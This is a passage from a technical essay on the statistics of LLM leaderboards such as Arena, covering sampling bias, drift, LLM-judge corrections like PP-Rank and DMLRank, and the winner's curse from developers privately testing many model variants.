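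The target also depends on which models are on the list. Suppose a developer adds A2, a copy of A that ties with it and has the same results against B and C. With unlimited votes spread equally over all six pairs, C now leads B by about 35 points, with A and A2 halfway between, because C usually beats A2 and B usually loses to it. The three original models are no longer level, even though voters' preferences haven't changed and the weights are perfect. New releases and retirements can therefore move scores in ways that no sampling correction addresses.

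### When the voters and prompts change

Weighting by counts is a poor substitute for weighting by probabilities when win rates change over time. Suppose a model beats a rival 60% of the time in its first month and 50% in its second, because users start asking harder questions. Traffic is equal in both months, but Arena shows the pair in 4% of battles in the first month and 1% in the second. The pooled win rate is 58%, since four fifths of the votes come from the first month. Weighting by the total count does not change this figure, because every vote on the pair gets the same weight. Dividing each vote's weight by the probability of choosing the pair at the time gives 55%, the average over the two months.

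That is a lead of 56 or 35 points. But the two models are now level, which is what someone choosing a model today wants to know, and neither method estimates the current difference. When there is drift, a claim that scores are unbiased needs to specify the period it covers.

Arena's population has changed a good deal. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, while LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* put the share in newer data at slightly more than half. Arena's choices about data also affect the population. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for duplicate prompts, which caps the number of copies of very common prompts and removes about 10% of votes. A year later, on four leaderboards, it limited Claude Fable 5's scores to votes cast from 1 July onwards, so those scores covered a different period from the scores of older rivals.

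The largest recent change involves direct chat, where a user talks to one chosen model. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly sampled models. It has counted new votes from these battles since 12 May 2026 and planned to add the earlier ones gradually over the following month. The additional votes narrow the intervals, but they come from longer and harder prompts, with more coding and earlier conversation on the screen.

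Arena found two biases in these votes. Users favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns. It therefore added two terms to the fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards:

log-odds that the left model wins = score gap + position term + same-developer term

The software estimates both terms along with the scores. This works if each bias is the same number of points for every model. A preference for continuity that helps one developer more than another would still distort the scores.

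The two terms do not correct for the change in prompts either. Suppose model A wins 60% of coding battles against B and 50% of all others. If coding rises from 30% to 50% of the votes, A's overall win rate rises from 53% to 55%, and its lead grows from 21 to 35 points. Both leads are correct for their mixture of prompts. Arena could separate the two effects by reporting a score for a fixed mixture alongside the current score.

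Direct-chat battles also have no ties, because Arena drops a battle when the user skips the vote. If one model wins 39% of its battles against another, ties 35% and loses 26%, counting ties as half-wins gives it a win rate of 56.5%, or a lead of 45 points. If everyone who would have called a tie skips instead, its win rate becomes 60% and its lead 70 points. The position and developer terms can't correct this, because losing the ties widens all the gaps instead of shifting them in one direction.

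### Scoring without the Bradley-Terry model

An evaluator can also drop the assumption that caused the problem with circular preferences. In an appendix, Chiang and colleagues sketched an alternative that averages the log-odds along every chain of comparisons leading to a model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more general method, DMLRank. It starts from the probability that each model wins on a given prompt, applies a formula chosen by the evaluator, and averages the result over prompts.

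The paper considers three formulas for scoring models. The Borda score is a model's average win rate against all the others. The Bradley-Terry projection finds the scores whose differences come closest to the pairs' actual log-odds. Rank centrality scores each model by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend on it if they switched to a different model at every step, more often to one that beats the current model.

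The choice can determine which model ranks first. In the next example, model A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. These rates are the same for every prompt.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 57.5% | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | 0.20 | 0.91 | −1.12 |
| Rank centrality | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

B comes first on two scores because it beats C by a wide margin. Rank centrality puts A first because a user leaving B goes to A 92% of the time, while a user leaving A goes to B 53% of the time. When every pair has the same number of votes, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit always ranks models by total wins, so it would give the same ranking as Borda. The three scores measure different things and none gives the true ranking, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the votes.

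DMLRank estimates the chosen score by training a machine-learning model to predict votes from prompts and calculating scores from the predictions. It then uses the real votes to correct those scores, dividing each vote's prediction error by the pair's selection probability and multiplying it by how strongly that pair affects the score. The augmented weighting of Hadad and colleagues uses the same idea. An analyst who doesn't know the selection probabilities can estimate them. Cross-fitting, which trains the predictor on one part of the data and applies it to another, prevents overfitting from distorting the correction.

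A single vote can produce a large correction to a model's score. Twenty equally sampled models form 190 pairs. If a model wins a vote that the predictor gave it a 55% chance of winning, the correction to its Borda score for that prompt is 0.45 × 190 / 19, or 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over thousands of prompts is reasonable, but rarely sampled pairs make it unstable.

Without the correction, the intervals miss the true value far too often. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, Frauen and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from the predictions alone had coverage of 17% for Borda, 9% for the Bradley-Terry projection and 12% for rank centrality. The corrected intervals had coverage of 94%, 90% and 91%. Corrected coverage for the Bradley-Terry projection did not clearly improve with more data. It was 85% at 2,000 prompts and 90% at 3,000.

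They also tested how dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption affects accuracy. A corrected estimator that used the assumption was the most accurate when the assumption was true, but the projection did better when it was false. An evaluator with few votes may therefore still prefer the simpler fit if the Bradley-Terry assumption is nearly correct.

On real Arena votes covering 32,980 prompts and 20 models, the three scores produced rankings broadly similar to an earlier published ranking. The Bradley-Terry projection differed most from that ranking. There is no true ranking to compare against, so these results don't establish which score is better.

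DMLRank can also choose which pairs to label. It favours pairs on which people disagree, pairs that strongly affect the score, and pairs that are cheap to label. In simulations, this reduced error by 4% to 15% compared with choosing pairs at random, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for all three scores.

Its guarantees assume independent observations and a fixed labelling rule, but Arena changes how often it samples leading models as votes come in. They also assume that votes are missing at random given the prompt. Users who skip when both answers are poor would violate this, and dividing by the platform's sampling probabilities would not recover their opinions. Arena could come closer to meeting the first two assumptions by freezing its sampling probabilities for a month at a time and analysing each month separately, but new models would then have to wait until the next month for their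 extra votes.

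## Adaptive human votes combined with an LLM judge: the PP-Rank experiments

PP-Rank, which Sargent and colleagues published in November 2026, lets a platform change its sampling probabilities after every vote, as long as those probabilities eventually stabilize. It also uses an LLM judge, a language model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. A prediction costs much less than a human vote, so an evaluator can collect many more predictions than votes and use them to narrow the confidence intervals.

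An LLM judge can't simply replace human voters. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues ranked 12 models using Arena data in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024). With GPT-4's judgements alone, the most likely position of seven models, including the top two, differed from the one that human votes gave. More judgements would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that even a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can be wrong about a model's score by 15 percentage points, if all its mistakes go in the same direction.

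### Correcting the judge with a smaller set of votes

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human votes to measure the judge's error and then subtract it. Their method generalises an old one from survey sampling. For a win rate, it is

estimate = judge's average without votes + average of (vote − judge)

The first average covers N comparisons that have only a judge's prediction, and the second covers n comparisons that have both a human vote and a judge's prediction.

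Suppose people compare models A and B 1,000 times, and A wins 55%. The LLM judge picks A in 61% of the same comparisons, and in 62% of another 20,000 that nobody voted on. The judge is 6 points too favourable to A, so the estimate of A's win rate is 62% − 6 points = 56%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the same bias appears in both sets of comparisons and cancels.

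The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − vote) / n + variance of judge / N)

With a large N, the width depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary from one comparison to the next. A judge that makes many errors can therefore produce a wider interval than the votes alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by multiplying the judge's predictions by a weight λ in both parts of the estimate. At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. For a win rate the best weight is

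λ = covariance of vote and judge / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge)

The table shows the example's margins of error, in percentage points, for two judges that differ only in how often they agree with the voters.

| Agreement with voters | Votes alone | Judge at full weight | Judge at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ± 3.1 | ± 2.8 | ± 2.5 (λ = 0.58) |
| 70% | ± 3.1 | ± 3.4 | ± 2.9 (λ = 0.38) |

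The evaluator has to estimate λ from the data, so the guarantee that the judge never makes things worse holds only in large samples.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a simple rule for how many human labels a judge saves. When judge-only data are plentiful, the share saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's and people's assessments of the difference between two systems. In the example, the better judge saves about 35% of the votes and the worse one about 15%. Squaring removes the sign, so even a judge that is usually wrong can help.

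Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is a problem when evaluating a new model that may be better than every available judge.

Xu and Sun (2026) add in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice. If a judge tends to agree with voters about code and disagree with them about essays, the overall correlation can be zero. The best single weight on the judge's predictions is then also zero, so PPI++ discards useful information. Their alternative uses the predictions only on the part of the data where they are informative. In their simplest example, where PPI++ gains nothing, this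 reduces the variance by up to 16%.

### Adding the sampling probabilities

Chatzi and colleagues were the first to use prediction-powered inference to build rank sets. Adding 990 human votes to GPT-4's judgements cut the number of misplaced models from seven to three. Combining the votes with judgements from either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave better results than the 990 votes alone, but combining them with GPT-3.5's judgements did not. Their method assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and in their test every pair had the same number of votes.

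PP-Rank drops the requirement of a fixed schedule. Its target is the set of Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair counts equally. For each model, let p be the probability of winning that the scores imply, f the judge's prediction, and Y the vote, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The software looks for the scores at which the following total is zero for every model:

(1/N) × Σ λ(f − p) + (1/T) × Σ [(Y − p) − λ(f − p)] / π

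The first sum runs over the model's pairings with every opponent on each of the N judge-only prompts. The second runs over the model's comparisons among all T votes, and π is the probability that the platform chose that pair at that moment. Dividing by π makes each pair count equally on average, which lets the judge's terms in the two sums cancel, whatever the judge's bias. With λ = 0, only the weighted votes remain, as in the estimator of Guo and Xu.

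The judge can also reduce the effect of the large weights that rarely shown pairs receive. With ten models there are 45 pairs. If the platform chooses uniformly at random 10% of the time, a pair that it otherwise never shows has a π of 0.1/45, so each vote on it gets a weight of 450. Suppose the scores imply an even match and the model wins. Without the judge, the vote adds 0.5 × 450 = 225 to the second sum. With the judge and a λ of 1, the vote adds (0.5 − 0.3) × 450 = 90 if the judge had given the model an 80% chance of winning, but (0.5 + 0.3) × 450 = 360 if it had given the model a 20% chance. A judge that is often wrong would therefore increase the variance when λ is 1.

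PP-Rank can give each pair its own weight λ, chosen to minimise the sum of the variances of the score estimates. In large samples, using the judge can't increase this sum, although an individual model's interval could still get wider.

### Assumptions and variance

The intervals rely on several assumptions:

- The platform's sampling probabilities settle down, so that early luck doesn't determine the long-run schedule.
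- Every pair always has at least some fixed positive probability of selection.
- The platform chooses each pair before it knows the vote.
- Prompts and preferences come from a population that doesn't change, and the judge-only prompts come from the same population.
- No model wins every comparison against another, because the scores could then be infinite.

A platform can enforce the minimum probability, but it can't always make the schedule settle. For example, if a rule favours the top five models and the fifth and sixth are exactly tied, those two may keep swapping places.

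The variance of the scores comes from the judge-only sample and the votes. The judge-only sample's contribution disappears as N grows much larger than T. The votes' contribution is a sum over all pairs, converted from wins to scores. Each pair adds the average squared difference between the vote's term and the judge's weighted term, divided by the pair's long-run sampling probability. For the same squared difference, halving a pair's sampling probability doubles its contribution.

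To rank the models, PP-Rank calculates an interval for every score gap and widens the intervals so that they all contain the true gaps at once with, say, 90% probability. It certifies one model as better than another if the whole interval for their gap is above zero, and builds the rank sets from these certified orderings. Unlike Arena's rank spreads, these rank sets limit the family-wise error rate for the whole table.

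### Ten models and 10,000 simulated votes

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from ten models. Ten LLM judges had scored every answer, and the researchers averaged their scores into a single judge. The dataset has no human votes on pairs, so the researchers simulated them with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The answer with the higher score won the vote, unless the scores were close enough to count as a tie, which happened in about 27.5% of comparisons. Each run used 10,000 simulated votes, 30,000 prompts with only judge scores, and one λ for all pairs.

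The PP-Rank experiments compared four sampling rules, all of which chose a pair of models uniformly at random 10% of the time. The rest of the time, the first rule picked pairs from the current top five models, the second favoured pairs with similar scores, and the third followed Arena's 2024 rule. The fourth imitated Arena's later practice by giving each model in the top 30% three times the weight of the others.

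The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the gaps between models. Each figure is the lowest coverage among the 45 gaps, over 1,000 runs.

| Sampling rule | Votes, unweighted | Votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Similar scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Arena 2024 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Leaders favoured | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

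Correct intervals would give figures of about 0.87 and 0.88 too. Even if all 45 intervals had exactly 90% coverage, the lowest of the 45 measured rates would usually be about 0.88 by chance. The unweighted intervals fail badly under three of the rules. With the top-five rule, at least one gap had an interval that missed the true value in 60% of runs.

PPI++ did even worse than the unweighted votes, probably because its judge-only average treats all pairs equally while its correction comes mostly from the pairs the platform favours, so the judge's bias no longer cancels. With the judge alone, the lowest coverage was zero under every rule.

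Arena's 2024 rule did little harm because it samples the pairs almost evenly. In the long run, an evenly matched pair gets at most about 23% more votes than a pair in which one model wins 90% of the time. Under the top-five rule, by contrast, a pair of leading models is about 40 times as likely to appear as a pair outside the top five. More votes narrow the intervals but don't remove the error from uneven sampling, so even under the 2024 rule the intervals could lose coverage on a leaderboard with millions of votes.

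### Certifying the best model

Sargent and colleagues measured how often valid intervals were narrow enough after 10,000 votes to certify the best model, meaning that the intervals correctly put it first and ruled out the other nine. With uniform sampling and weighted votes, this happened in 38% of 200 runs.

A targeted rule raised the rate to 52%. After every vote, it checked which models could still be first, and 90% of the time it picked a pair that included at least one of them. Adding the judge to the same targeted sampling raised the rate to 74%. With 200 runs, each percentage has a margin of error of six or seven points, so both improvements are probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

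In the main experiment with the top-five rule, the judge reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 36%. Without a judge, the same precision would require about 15,500 votes instead of 10,000. The average score interval became 19% narrower, but the average rank set shrank only from 2.07 positions to 1.87. PP-Rank put all ten models in the right order in 36% of runs, compared with 29% for weighted votes alone.

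The gains were larger for some specific claims. In 88.5% of runs, up from 65.5%, PP-Rank certified that Yi-6B was among the three weakest models. A developer who needs to test one such claim may benefit more from a judge than the average rank set suggests.

### Why every pair still needs human votes

Because people disagree, even a judge that correctly estimates that 60% of voters prefer A can't predict every individual vote. If it could, the correction would be zero and the platform could stop collecting human votes. Only votes on a pair can show the judge's error on that pair.

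Sargent and colleagues consider noisy preferences of this kind when the probability of showing a pair falls to zero. They prove that, however good the judge is, no estimator of the pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and also behave stably under small changes in the true rate.

Suppose the probability of showing an evenly matched pair at vote t is 1/√t. The pair gets about 200 of the first 10,000 votes and 2,000 of the first million. With human votes alone, the margin of error falls from about 7 percentage points to 2.2. The estimate still converges, but at the usual rate a hundred times as many votes would have reduced the margin to 0.7. Guo and Xu's theory covers some schedules like this and gives each option its own slower convergence rate.

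### What a good judge saves

A good LLM judge lets a platform reduce random exploration, though not to zero. Sargent and colleagues start from an exploration rate that would be acceptable with human votes alone and calculate the largest variance it could produce. They then find the lower rate at which PP-Rank has the same worst-case variance, and update that rate as votes arrive.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with four models priced at $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens. Except during random exploration, the platform always showed the two cheapest models. Each run had 5,000 votes and 50,000 judge-only prompts. They varied how well the judge's predictions tracked the true probability that a voter would prefer each model.

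| Judge's correlation with the true probability | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The intervals were 0% to 4% narrower than with votes alone, so the savings did not reduce precision. But the savings shrink quickly as the judge gets worse, and a correlation of 0.71 with the true probability is already hard for a judge to reach.

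These costs include only the answers shown to voters, but a real judge usually needs the answers it compares as input. If all four models answered 50,000 extra prompts, they would generate 200,000 answers, compared with 10,000 for the votes, and this would cost far more than the method saves. The savings are therefore realistic only for a platform that already has the answers, for example from earlier evaluations.

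### Simulated voters, a fixed end date and no drift

The simulated voter in the ten-model test is a reward model that always votes the same way on the same two answers, so it is more predictable than people, who can disagree. The researchers also scaled the judge's predictions to match this voter as closely as possible, using prompts excluded from the test. With real voters, the judge might raise the certification rate by less than the 22 points seen here. Chatzi and colleagues used real votes but sampled the pairs evenly, so neither experiment measures how much a judge helps when a platform collects real votes adaptively.

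The intervals are also valid only at a stopping point set in advance. In the certification test, the targeted rule checked the rank sets after every vote, but every run continued to 10,000 votes. A developer who stopped as soon as the new model ranked first would lose the 90% guarantee and need a method that allows stopping at any time.

Drift can affect the votes, the judge-only prompts or both. In the example with models A and B, the better judge at its best weight gives an estimate of 55.6%. If the 20,000 judge-only comparisons came from an old benchmark on which the judge picks A 66% of the time instead of 62%, the estimate would rise to 57.9%, and adding more prompts from that benchmark would not lower it. Sargent and colleagues leave changing preferences and judges that learn from incoming votes to future work.

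## Private testing of many variants: the dispute over "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A developer can also influence a leaderboard before its model appears there, by testing several versions in private and releasing only the best. Arena allows this, showing unreleased models to voters under code names and sending the scores to the developer. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice inflated the scores of a few large companies. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this interest.

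### What the audit found

From January to March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 Arena battles with a script that asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The answers pointed to 64 private models from ten providers. On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google had ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

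The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. The researchers also couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how many of Meta's 27 variants were candidates for the same public entry, or whether Meta used Arena scores to choose among them.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also compares how often Arena showed each company's models. One Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles on their busiest days. The highest figures were 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. These peaks exaggerate the differences, because each is the highest share for any of a company's models on any day, and a day's sample contained only 100 to 204 battles. Google had about 25 models in the data and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances to get a high share by luck. But luck can't explain the whole gap, because Google's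 peak was 52 battles out of 152, about ten standard errors above what a true rate of 10% would give.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the benefit of private testing by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above that average. Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants. The first gain implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while the second implies about 65.

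Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. This 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so one version was probably better, though perhaps not by that much.

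### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents. Each score is right on average, but the highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. If the developer releases the top-scoring variant, its score will overstate its strength by about 15 points on average.

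That can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's top model beat the 20th-ranked one only 58% of the time, a gap of 56 points. If the models in between were evenly spaced, 15 points would equal about five places.

Now suppose Arena collects another 1,200 votes on the released variant. Luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect the new ones, so a score from the new votes alone is right on average. If Arena pools old and new votes, half the overstatement remains.

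| Published score | Average overstatement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Private test votes only | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Private test votes and equally many fresh votes | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Fresh votes only | 0 | 10.0 |

Pooling has a slightly lower typical error (root mean squared error) because it uses twice as many votes, but most of its errors favour the developer. The small gain in accuracy does not justify favouring the developer on a leaderboard where some rivals tested only one model.

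Inverse probability weighting can't remove this bias, because it comes from the developer's choice of which variant to publish and not from uneven sampling. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for benchmarks, where each model's score is unbiased on its own and sorting the scores introduces the bias. Weighting by the probability of publication wouldn't work either, because once the votes are in, that probability is one for the top variant and zero for the others.

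### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the simulation's large gain came from an arbitrarily chosen variance, since the highest of many random numbers can be as high as one likes if the numbers vary enough. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and Arena argued that even this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Arena also pointed out that the two identical Aya models had overlapping confidence intervals.

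*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, separates two effects. With a limited number of votes, luck inflates the winning variant's score. But if the variants differ in quality, private testing also helps the developer find a better model, which Arena considers part of a benchmark's job. Arena also says that the simulation only drew normally distributed numbers and did not use the Bradley-Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, but its result still depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

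The two sides nearly agree about luck. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* considers 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, which gives each score a standard error of 6.3 points. Its formula for the gain is

standard error × √(2 ln N)

where N is the number of variants. This gives 17.7 points, but the formula is an upper approximation. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points, close to Arena's 11.

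In the appendix, the researchers also respond to the point about real differences. They consider identical variants unrealistic because developers test models with different training data or settings. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers' formula gives a gain of about 56 points from 50 variants. Most of that gain would remain even with unlimited votes, and they call all of it selection bias.

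With the exact expected maximum, the winner scores about 47 points above the family's average. About 43 of those points are real, and only the other 4 or so are luck, which is the error in the winner's score. The luck is smaller than with identical variants because real differences mostly determine which variant wins. When the variants differ, the developer gains more from private testing, but the published score is more accurate.

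### Fairness and real improvement

The 43 points reflect a real preference for that variant among Arena's voters, but they can still be unfair to a developer who could test only one. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's tests were unusual, though, because the researchers had submitted variants for their study and say the company had not tested privately before. The Decoder reported that Arena's team also acknowledged that its support for developers could vary.

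Testing private variants gives a provider data as well as scores. Cohere's share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts scored by an LLM judge. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

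Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with no human votes can't establish a gain on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment still suggests that a model can become much better at Arena-style prompts without becoming better in general. Neither fresh votes from the same users nor a correction for noise would reveal the difference, because the problem is the choice of what to measure.

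Arena also disputed the share of the leaderboard's data that went to open models, mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. Arena said the paper reported 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. The paper's current version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that only publish their weights, for a total close to Arena's figure. Arena samples the best models more often. This need not bias the scores if Arena reweights the votes, but it gives the leading companies more prompts and narrower confidence intervals.

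### The preliminary-score rule

Before the dispute, Arena published a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Every vote that had helped the developer choose the model could therefore count towards its public score. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

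That rule would not have applied to a developer who tested exactly ten variants. With 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants has a score about 12 points too high. Collecting another 2,000 votes for that variant and pooling them with the old ones would reduce the error to 6 points.

The current rule, from Arena's April 2026 policy, covers more models. Any model that Arena tested anonymously keeps a preliminary score until it has collected "enough fresh votes" after its release. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the votes from testing still count. If they do, the overstatement shrinks only in proportion to their share of the total. Reducing it by 90% would take nine new votes for every test vote, or 18,000 after a test with 2,000 votes.

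Developers can still withdraw an unreleased variant, and Arena sends the variant's results only to them. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it continues until it can publish the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. If all variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores is about 20 points too high on average, and the highest of three is about 8 points too high.

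### Splitting the data

An evaluator who cannot collect more votes can split the existing ones, using half to choose the winner and the other half to estimate its score. In the example with ten variants, the published score would be unbiased, but its standard error would be 14 points instead of 10.

Splitting the votes also makes the choice worse. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner chosen with all the votes is on average 10.9 points better than the family's average, compared with 8.9 points when only half the votes are used. Collecting fresh votes after the choice avoids this loss, and only the winner needs them, so a platform with constant traffic has little reason to split.

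Splitting is more useful for benchmarks because they often have a fixed number of questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeat the split many times and average the results, so the score depends less on one lucky split. Their method, SIREN, starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts or programs. In each split, it uses one part of the data to set a weight for each candidate and the other part to score the weighted mixture.

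The weights keep the normal approximation valid, which a sudden switch from one winner to another would break, but they also change what the method measures. In the main experiments, two candidates with accuracies of 80% and 70% would get weights of about 52% and 48%. Their combined score would be about 75%, which is the average accuracy for a developer who picks almost at random between them. Modeling a developer who always releases the better candidate would require weights that favor it more strongly, and the approximation would then need more data.

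### Correcting the winner's score

Other methods use all the data to choose the winner and then adjust its score. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up, which means the winner's score follows a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The paper's conditional interval contains the true values under which the observed score would not be surprising, given this cut-off. The table shows the results, relative to the winner's observed score, for independent scores with a standard error of 10 points.

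| Winner's lead | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −11 | −75 to +18 |
| 15 points | −1 | −28 to +20 |
| 30 points | 0 | −20 to +20 |

A clear winner's score needs almost no correction, but when the top scores are close, the interval is so wide that it is nearly useless. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that the interval can even become infinitely long when the best options are nearly tied, as they are when a developer tests several versions of the same model.

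Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid method. It starts with wider intervals, one per candidate, that together contain all the candidates' true scores with high probability. The winner's final interval cannot extend beyond the winner's wide interval. If the wide intervals account for 0.5 of the 5 percentage points of permitted error, the lower limit for the best of ten is at most 35 points below the observed score.

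In exchange, the hybrid's 95% coverage holds only on average over all the variants that might have won, not separately for each possible winner, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid can't return to the ordinary interval when one variant clearly stands out, because it has already used part of the error budget.

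A developer can also add some randomness to its choice of variant, which makes it easier to correct for selection but sometimes selects a worse variant. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, report that their version selects almost as well as ordinary ranking and gives shorter intervals than existing methods.

Shrinkage moves every score towards the average of its family. The share of the distance that remains is

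true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the true scores and the noise both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer among ten variants will typically score about 22 points above the average. Shrinkage halves this to 11, which is the winner's real advantage on average. This needs no extra votes, but the evaluator has to estimate how much the variants' true scores differ, and ten noisy scores give only a rough estimate. The usual formula also assumes that true scores are normally distributed.

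Xu and colleagues avoid that assumption by simulating the selection. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models again, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale this excess to the benchmark's real size. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they estimate that the leading scores of 79.2% were 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

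To check the method, they chose winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average absolute error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. It was less reliable on small benchmarks. On one with 50 customer-service tasks, it subtracted 5.9 points from a winning score that was only 4.4 points too high.

All of these adjustments require the losing variants' scores, or at least the runner-up's. The public leaderboard doesn't show these scores, so Arena or the developer would have to make the correction. Estimating the winner's score from fresh votes doesn't require knowing how many variants the developer tried.

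### When developers reuse a test set

Fresh data is harder to obtain when a competition scores every submission on the same hidden questions. Developers can then learn about the answers from the scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 200 sets of random guesses. About 100 will score above 50%. Combining those by majority vote on each question gives a new submission that scores about 60%, although it would get about 50% on new questions.

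The Ladder mechanism, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt introduced in 2015, limits what each submission reveals. The leaderboard keeps a developer's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old score.

In the example, suppose the developer's best score is 50% and the step is five percentage points. The chance that at least one of the 200 random submissions would change the displayed score is only about 13%, so the developer would usually have nothing to combine. However, a real improvement of four points would also stay hidden. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the displayed score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far. Their bound on the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of questions, slower than the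 usual square root.

The Ladder is less necessary for Arena because users keep writing new prompts. Some prompts do recur, though. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Test reuse is a much more direct problem when a developer reruns a fixed safety test until the model passes.

### Several public copies

Publishing every score would not fully remove the advantage of submitting many variants. Hays and colleagues studied developers who publicly release identical copies of a model, with no private testing. Each copy gives the developer another chance at first place. They proved that releasing copies can help the developer even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, provided the developer's model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning.

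Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each developer to rank its own models. When the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits copies A and B and ranks A first. If A scores higher, nothing changes, and if B scores higher, both get A's score. The developer's top score is A's in either case, so submitting B adds almost nothing. This works only if the developer ranks the copies without knowing their votes. After a private test, the developer could rank the luckier copy first, so Arena would still have to discard the old votes.

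## Leaderboards that can be checked at any time: SERPANT and its successors

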